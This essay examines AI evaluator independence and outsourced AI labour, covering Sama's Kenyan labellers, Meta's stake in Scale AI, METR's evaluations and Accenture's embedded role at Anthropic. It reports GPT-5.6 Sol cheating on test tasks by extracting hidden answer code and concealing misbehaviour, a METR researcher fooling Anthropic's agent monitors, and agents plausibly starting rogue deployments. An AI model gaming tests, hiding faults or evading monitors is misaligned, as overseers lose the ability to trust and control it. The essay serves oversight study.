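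Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" firm. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) read hundreds of pages of the two companies' documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. He found three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in separate teams on passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

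OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, at a time when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Sama disputed much of what they told Perrigo:

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could have only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

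Sama also said that the $12.50 had to cover its buildings and equipment, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers. This is reasonable, and the gap between $12.50 and $2 was certainly not all profit. Sama told Quartz, in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire, that monthly pay was $210 to $323, which it said was more than double the Kenyan minimum wage. It declined to tell Perrigo which jobs paid near the top of its hourly range.

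All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty, and would see only a limited amount of explicit material. The reply suggests that OpenAI cared about the workers' conditions but relied on Sama's assurances about them. Perrigo's interviews with the four workers contradicted those assurances, or at least showed serious disagreement about them.

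Sama and OpenAI disagree about why their work together ended early. In February 2022, Sama began a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document listed some under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added instructions covering illegal material after the work began, and that Sama stopped the pilot as soon as its East African staff objected. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months ahead of schedule, and dismissed people who had not vetted the request properly.

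Sama's managers gave their staff another reason for ending the OpenAI work, an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook that Perrigo's magazine, TIME, had published on 14 February. It reported that moderators watched videos of killings and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have played a part. Most of the labellers moved to other tasks and lost their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One of them told Perrigo that they had asked to continue the work because they relied on it to feed their families.

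Paying the workers more would have cost little. If the whole $200,000 was for labour at the contract rate, it bought 16,000 hours, and another $2 an hour for every worker would have cost about $32,000 before tax. That would have at least doubled most workers' take-home pay. But nothing in the published terms would have obliged Sama to pass on a higher rate from OpenAI. The client would have to specify wages, workloads and counselling in the contract, and check them by talking to the workers.

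The effect on the quality of the labels is harder to judge. A worker who handles 250 passages in nine hours has just over two minutes for each. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which take most people about four minutes to read. At Sama's figure of 70 passages, the worker would have nearly eight minutes for each. Some passages were also hard to label. One worker asked OpenAI how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw records no answer. There is reason to suspect errors, but neither company has published an error rate, and the filter did go into ChatGPT. As with the private prisons in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's study, a contractor can save money on whatever the client does not measure.

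Richard Mathenge, who had labelled text for ChatGPT, was one of 150 workers who voted in May 2023 to form an African Content Moderators Union. Perrigo later reported that Mathenge and three former colleagues had also petitioned Kenya's Parliament to investigate outsourcing by big technology companies.

The main lawsuits concern Sama's moderation work for Facebook and do not target OpenAI, but the courts must decide whether a client can leave all responsibility to its contractor. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued in 2022, and about 185 others followed in 2023. Meta, Facebook's parent company, argued that it did not operate in Kenya or directly employ the workers. The Court of Appeal in Nairobi ruled in September 2024 that the case against Meta could go ahead, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The moderators want $1.6 billion. The labour court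 has since ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, according to allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*. The case came before that court again on 19 October 2026. The moderators have not yet proved their claims, as Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) makes clear.

A ruling against Meta would give clients a financial reason to inspect their contractors. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that focuses on Africa's technology sector, is also calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026). Meta says it already requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counsellors on site, conditions similar to those OpenAI thought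 were in place at Sama.

Workers also bear the risk that the client will leave. Sama stopped doing moderation and text labelling in 2023 but kept labelling other data for Meta. In April 2026, Meta ended a large contract and Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI, founded in 2016, pays people to write and label training data. Some of these workers are historians and scientists with advanced degrees, and Verdict reports that a single annotation can cost up to $100. Scale's research arm designs tests for AI models. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop.

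According to Scale AI's announcement, the company and the institute would develop the tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding, and Scale would run them. Developers could volunteer their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. The government would avoid the expense of building its own testing facilities, but developers could withhold bad results from it.

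Scale was never entirely neutral. It compared its evaluations to college readiness tests, but it also sold training data to the companies whose models would take them, so it had an interest in the scores. But it served many rival developers and had no evident reason to favour one of them.

Four months later, in June 2025, Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for $14.3 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but kept his seat on Scale's board (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*). Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were expected to follow him, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

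Customers reacted within days. R&D World reports that Google gave up a partnership worth about $200 million a year because it did not want to share strategic information with a supplier close to Meta. Training data can reveal much about what a developer is trying to build. Microsoft and Musk's xAI were also considering leaving, according to Verdict.

OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence that Meta's purchase drove customers away from Scale. OpenAI's finance chief first said that the company would keep working with Scale, Fortune (2025) reported, and a few days later the company confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. But a spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the purchase because it needed more specialised data.

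Scale insisted that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data, Data Phoenix reports. Meta's shares carry no voting rights, which supports the claim of independence, but the conflict of interest remains. Wang sits on Scale's board while working for Meta, and Scale's managers know that Meta owns nearly half of the business. Even without a vote, Meta could benefit from a lenient test of its own model or from early knowledge of a rival's. Nobody has produced evidence that either has happened.

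Scale did not lose its standing as an evaluator everywhere. Google stopped buying its data, reportedly because it worried about confidentiality rather than biased test scores. In October 2025, four months after the purchase, South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with Scale on AI safety, as Scale AI (2025) announced. Verdict expected the US government to remain a customer. Governments may have less to fear because they have no unreleased models for Meta to learn about. A rival developer would have to give Scale its unreleased model, which is probably riskier than sharing training data.

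An evaluator can therefore be acceptable when it signs and have a serious conflict a few months later, even if nobody breaks the contract, so checking its ownership only at the start is not enough. A contract could require the evaluator to report any sale of its shares to a company whose models it tests, and let the client suspend the work, recover its own material and have someone else repeat recent tests. The same clause could cover new commercial ties, which matter for evaluators such as Accenture that are also business partners of the developer.

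A government that relies on the evaluator should have the same rights. Otherwise it would have to accept the new owner or lose its testing capacity, because it may have none of its own. In Scale's case, the government turned to an outsider partly to avoid building any.

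## An unpaid evaluator on the developers' terms: METR

METR is a non-profit, so nobody can buy a stake in it the way Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI. It also refuses payment from AI companies for assessing their risks. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the developer largely decides how much METR sees, how long it has and, in some cases, what it may publish.

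### Where METR came from and who funds it

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, directed the centre. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) says the centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the project. She still runs METR. The team published its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023. That December, it became a separate organisation and took the name METR.

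Donors provide nearly all of METR's income. The first large sum, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers.

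METR does accept free access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which developers bill customers, so METR would otherwise have to buy this computing. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million in commitments, METR could presumably pay for much of this itself. But no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model, so it depends on developers much more for access than for tokens. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

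Not every evaluator thinks refusing payment is the right policy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in older and larger industries. METR's rule works only as long as philanthropists are willing to pay for something that benefits very rich companies.

### The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic

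In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and named METR as a suitable candidate. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, according to Infobae. Sacks was already in a dispute with Amodei over regulation, and in August he had argued that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (Fortune, 2026), referring to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He had a political reason to attack METR, but his concern about its independence could still be valid.

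Several METR researchers used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* notes that one of them, Joe Benton, had just arrived from Anthropic. Few people outside the developers know how to test these models, so any competent evaluator will probably employ some of the developers' former staff.

The alleged tie to investors is much less clear. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, claimed in a post with nearly 5 million views that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supports METR with wealth from his Anthropic shares. The money supposedly passes through Good Ventures, his foundation, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all his shares and that he does not personally benefit from them.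 Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's published donor list includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete.

Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. The foundation would therefore prefer Anthropic to do well, but this could distort a review only if the foundation funded METR and METR's researchers cared about the value of the foundation's shares, and nobody has shown either.

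Social ties are probably a bigger problem for METR's independence than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of the developers' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

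METR answers such charges mainly with its published policies. It takes no money from AI companies or their employees, tries to reduce conflicts of interest, and promises that its reports will disclose any that remain. These policies address the concern about money well, but disclosing a friendship doesn't remove its influence. Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions.

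In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer. METR (2026) criticised the strength of the reasoning in several places. It thought Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions might be unreliable because the model could tell when it was being tested, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In the same month a METR researcher finished three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors "with modest effort".

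An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish this. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Disagreeing with a conclusion that a release depends on would be a harder test of METR's independence.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: what OpenAI supplied and what it could block

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR lists what OpenAI provided:

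- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards
- the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- a guide that helps outside assessors set up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- updated answers to parts of a questionnaire about OpenAI's models and safety practices.

OpenAI also shared some of its own test scores and reports of incidents inside the company. These mattered a great deal because METR's main measurement failed. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on the test tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

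METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and above 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. It considered none of these numbers robust. METR still concluded, from OpenAI's scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR had to rely on the developer's own figures where an independent measurement would have been most useful.

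OpenAI's incident reports had a similar role, showing that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. But it warned that a later model that showed fewer faults might have learned to hide them. METR wrote that outsiders who test a model before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

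METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement and disclosed in its note on independence that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". According to a footnote, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone. Yet OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block us from sharing conclusions about risk" if those conclusions depended on non-public information.

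OpenAI had imposed the same condition before, and METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the same note. After the GPT-5 evaluation, Lucas Sato of METR listed some of what OpenAI's review had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He too said that the conclusions and tone were unaffected. But METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, and readers could not check all of that evidence for themselves.

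When a developer can block publication, it is hard to know why METR hasn't published a report on a model. METR may not have tested the model, may have run out of time, or may have found something that the developer refused to release. If METR does publish a report that finds little danger, and it tested the model honestly, the finding is as reliable as it would be if the developer had no right to block it.

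### The Frontier Risk Report: five stages and a silent exit

METR tried different terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to a joint assessment of the AI agents they use inside their own companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a process with roughly these stages:

1. In answer to a questionnaire, each company gave METR non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was.
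2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR could object to redactions.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date. It made minor edits in response to their comments.

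METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. This was an improvement on the terms of the Sol evaluation, which came out a month later. The assessment also covered all of a company's AI use over a period and was not tied to any product launch. That makes sense if a model can do damage inside the company months before the public sees it.

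The companies still kept considerable power. In its summary statement on redactions, METR says that the companies withheld nothing important to its findings, apart from cases it flags in the text. METR alone judged what was important, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships.

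Any company could also leave silently, for any reason, before it approved the use of its information. Four companies appear in the report, and the public would not know if a fifth had started and dropped out. A company with bad results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so readers would have learned more if METR had been required to announce exits.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR had said it would need this kind of access to detect a model that hides its misbehaviour. Gyges objects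 that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it, and this seems correct.

Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator rule out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. METR meets the financial part. Whether it meets the operational part is debatable, since it uses free tokens from the developers and can't do much of its work without their consent. It can test publicly downloadable models without permission, as it did with several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

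### How long evaluators get

Time limits an evaluation as much as secrecy does. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports, with an AI model's help and some spot checks. The main cases since late 2024 are these:

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing before release |
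|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; first access four weeks before release |
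| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US centre | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US centre | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

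Earlier tests could be much longer. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and outside testers had roughly two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch. Those tests are not directly comparable because they were looser, with many individuals probing successive versions of a model.

The table doesn't show a steady decline, and it omits the many models for which nobody published a figure. But some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to test a model when they used to get weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits further reduced what they could do in that time.

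The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Only the GPT-5 evaluation comes close, and METR spent about three of its four weeks on the actual work.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat runs that failed. Apollo Research, for example, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second version two days after the first. It decided to give no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Longer evaluations also have drawbacks, because the developer must assign staff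 to help, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

### From black box to white box

Charnock and colleagues also propose a scale for how deeply an evaluator can look. It combines access to the model with information about it:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
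| AL1, black box | Send it questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey box | See some internal values and train it further on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as test methods and how well the filters perform | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white box | Inspect and change its internal states, and choose how further training alters it | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

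If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with black-box access who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Further training can reveal abilities that the model has but normally refuses to use. White-box access lets the evaluator look inside the model for signs of deception that never show in its answers.

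Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. An evaluator could work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and a leaked method for defeating the model's safeguards would help criminals. The worry is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which covered only public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the danger by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting and recording what evaluators do, or having them work on site.

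The code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and the three levels are an attempt to define it. METR's access to the Sol model itself was black-box by this scale, which counts both the version without safeguards and the raw reasoning as black-box access. The scale does not cover publication rights, so an evaluator with white-box access could still need the developer's permission to tell anyone what it found.

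### Does voluntary evaluation reassure people too much?

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think that evaluators like METR do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if somebody has to act on the result, and they know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a developer to delay or withhold a model. Meanwhile, the public hears that independent experts have tested the model and assumes they would speak up if something were badly wrong.

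They also argue that a company that may be building something catastrophic should have to show that it is safe, and that voluntary evaluation reverses this burden of proof. The company carries on unless an outsider shows that the model is dangerous, and the outsider may have had three working days and no access to the model's internals. This objection is strong because it applies even if the evaluators are honest. A short test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, but a developer can easily present it as strong evidence.

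METR agrees with much of this. It wrote that readers should not interpret the Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight", and that it had not designed the Frontier Risk Report to provide robust accountability. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its tests as informal pilots and said that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. So if METR misses a danger, the developer can't fairly claim that METR approved the model. But these warnings are in footnotes and specialist forums, and most people who hear that METR tested a model will never read them.

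The critics are less convincing when they say that evaluators themselves shifted the burden of proof. Developers could release models without proving them safe before METR existed, and they still could if METR closed, with less outside scrutiny. METR would have made things worse only if its work reduced the pressure for laws, either by making people complacent or by drawing away money and talent. That is possible, but the critics have not measured it. METR's findings can also increase the pressure. For example, it has warned about rogue deployments, which it expects to become harder to shut down.

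Defenders of evaluation reply that a law requiring outside tests would be useless without people who know how to run them. Somebody has to develop the methods, train the staff and work out how a company can share secrets safely. American drug law also grew in stages, and Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked until 1962, decades after the Food and Drug Administration was created. Legislators have begun to ask for outside evaluation of AI, and they can now draw on several years of practice.

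This reply is persuasive about skills and methods, but less so about terms. Legislators who copy current practice could also copy the silent exit and the developer's control over redactions, terms METR accepted because it had no power to insist on better ones. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and could start by asking the companies to give up the silent exit.

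## A paid evaluator that is also a business partner: Accenture at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm with about 799,000 employees, as the first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outsider that works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate Claude, and Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use Claude. METR, by contrast, refuses payment from the developers it assesses and doesn't sell their products.

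### The pledges of September 2026

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other developers.

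The rest of his plan depends on this step. If several developers agree to slow down, each needs to know that the others are doing so. Testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its successor is progressing, but someone who watches the training can find out.

Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has admitted the comparison is only partly apt. Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its supervisors, who work for the regulator.

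According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman replied on X that evaluators with this kind of access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI had not presented a plan by mid-October. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

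### What Anthropic and Accenture agreed

Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first agreement. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, leads the work. Its staff are to evaluate models, attack them as a malicious user would, check whether the models behave as Anthropic intends, and test the safeguards. Faculty has tested models for several leading developers, according to Accenture, and built an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the Covid-19 pandemic. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI.

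Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. When Anthropic announced the agreement, no standard existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and many details were still open. The published terms don't give Accenture the power to stop a release. Anthropic also said it would keep training and releasing models during the evaluations, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports.

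Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but they describe the purpose differently. Anthropic says the money is for "building capacity in this area", which appears to mean embedded evaluation. Accenture's press release describes it as an investment in AI safety. The difference could matter because Anthropic already spends heavily on safety research and could count much of that spending as an investment in AI safety in general. Under either description, the $1 billion is not a fee for Accenture, and the companies have stated an expectation, not a commitment.

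Accenture's share would average $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue, but nearly three times what METR raised in six months. If the companies do spend the money on evaluation, they could greatly enlarge a small field.

### How other business can bias an evaluator

Accenture and Anthropic were already close partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. According to TechInformed, tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which made Accenture the tool's largest customer. CIMdata reports that the two companies also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new Claude-based services. They have also launched a joint cybersecurity product, Cyber.AI.

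These ties can bias an evaluation even if Anthropic pays Accenture the same fee whatever it finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Accenture makes a profit of $100 million a year from Claude-related services, and its evaluators find a serious flaw. Reporting it frankly would lead some clients to postpone their projects, reducing that profit by 5%, or $5 million. If the evaluators played down the flaw, there would be a 4% chance of this being discovered later, and the scandal would then cost Accenture $75 million. The expected cost of playing down the flaw is therefore $3 million, which is $2 million less than the cost of reporting it frankly. A firm with no Claude business would lose nothing by reporting the flaw frankly and would avoid the risk of a scandal.

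Accenture loses the $5 million because its own clients read the report, even if Anthropic threatens no one. If Anthropic could also reduce the joint business in response to bad news, the pressure on Accenture would be greater.

A paid evaluator can be biased without knowingly hiding a serious flaw, which few would do for $2 million. Evaluators decide which tests to run, how long to pursue an odd result and how strongly to word a finding. The evidence often leaves them wide discretion, so an evaluator who would prefer good news can often find a respectable reason to report it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the particular settings of the tests.

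Accenture could reduce the risk by separating the evaluators from the people who sell Claude services, with different managers and bonuses that don't depend on those sales. Neither company has said publicly whether Accenture does this. Any separation is incomplete at the top, because Marc Warner runs Faculty and is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

Accenture also has reasons to be careful. It has thousands of clients and a reputation worth far more than its Anthropic business, whereas a small testing firm might close if it lost one developer. This argument has some force, but Arthur Andersen was also a large firm with many other clients, and it still approved Enron's accounts.

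Accenture also has a direct interest in finding some flaws. If Claude leaks a client's data or breaks its systems, the client may well blame the consultants who installed it, so Accenture has good reason to test thoroughly for failures that business customers would notice. It has much less commercial reason to look for signs that Claude could help someone build a biological weapon, or might escape control inside Anthropic, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not its clients.

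### The researchers' conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, was among them. They set three minimum conditions, which AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes. Accenture clearly fails one of them:

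| Condition | Does Accenture satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | Apparently yes. Accenture is a listed company, and there is no public sign that a developer controls it. |
| The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier developers | No. It runs a joint business group with Anthropic, uses Claude Code on a very large scale and sells Claude-based services. |
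| The evaluator accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings | Unclear. There is no public sign of such a payment, but the detailed terms are not public. |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also compares the joint business group with the letter's condition on other business. That condition also affects the third condition. A contract can promise a fixed fee, but if Anthropic gave Accenture more joint work after a favourable report, the work would be a reward for the findings. An outsider could hardly tell such a reward from ordinary business, but could much more easily check whether the two companies had other dealings at all, so the researchers were right to ask for both conditions.

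METR refuses fees, but the researchers did not ask evaluators to do so. A specialist firm could charge Anthropic for an evaluation and still meet all three conditions if it sold developers nothing else. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses a stricter definition, calling evaluators under contract to a developer "second-party" and reserving "third-party" for outside researchers. By that definition, Accenture is a second party, although Amodei promised third-party evaluators in his essay.

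Most large consultancies probably help clients adopt AI models, so the condition on other business would exclude many of the firms that could quickly put hundreds of people on this work. The non-profits that meet the condition are small. Developers would therefore have fewer embedded evaluators, at least for some years, though more trustworthy ones.

Anthropic's criteria for independence are weaker than the researchers' on this point, because they rule out evaluators that depend on Anthropic but not those that do business with it. Accenture, with revenue of $70 billion, doesn't depend financially on Anthropic, even if the two do a great deal of business together. It could therefore meet the financial criterion and still have the conflict that worried the researchers.

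### Anthropic's reasons for paying now

Anthropic says governments or a pooled fund should eventually pay evaluators, as it proposed in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It is paying Accenture directly for now because of the "importance and urgency of this work", and it plans to try several funding models with different evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, similarly explains that neither pooled nor government funding exists yet for this work.

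This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the fee. Amodei thinks a badly behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, waiting for a law or an industry agreement would be a mistake. Anthropic also disclosed the direct payment in its announcement.

But urgency doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a business partner when it could have paid a firm that sells no Claude services. Anthropic most likely chose Accenture because few such firms have enough skilled staff, while Accenture has both Faculty's experience and the money to hire. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it had said this and explained how it meant to handle the conflict of interest.

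Anthropic also says that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This is the right principle, since a developer that relies on an evaluator instead of doing its own testing can make the public less safe. Anthropic's spending on internal tests and its response to findings will show whether it acts on the principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, Amodei (2026) opposed letting developers escape liability by complying with AI regulation. This is encouraging because liability gives developers a motive for internal testing.

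### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund, into which every frontier developer pays, would break the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's income.

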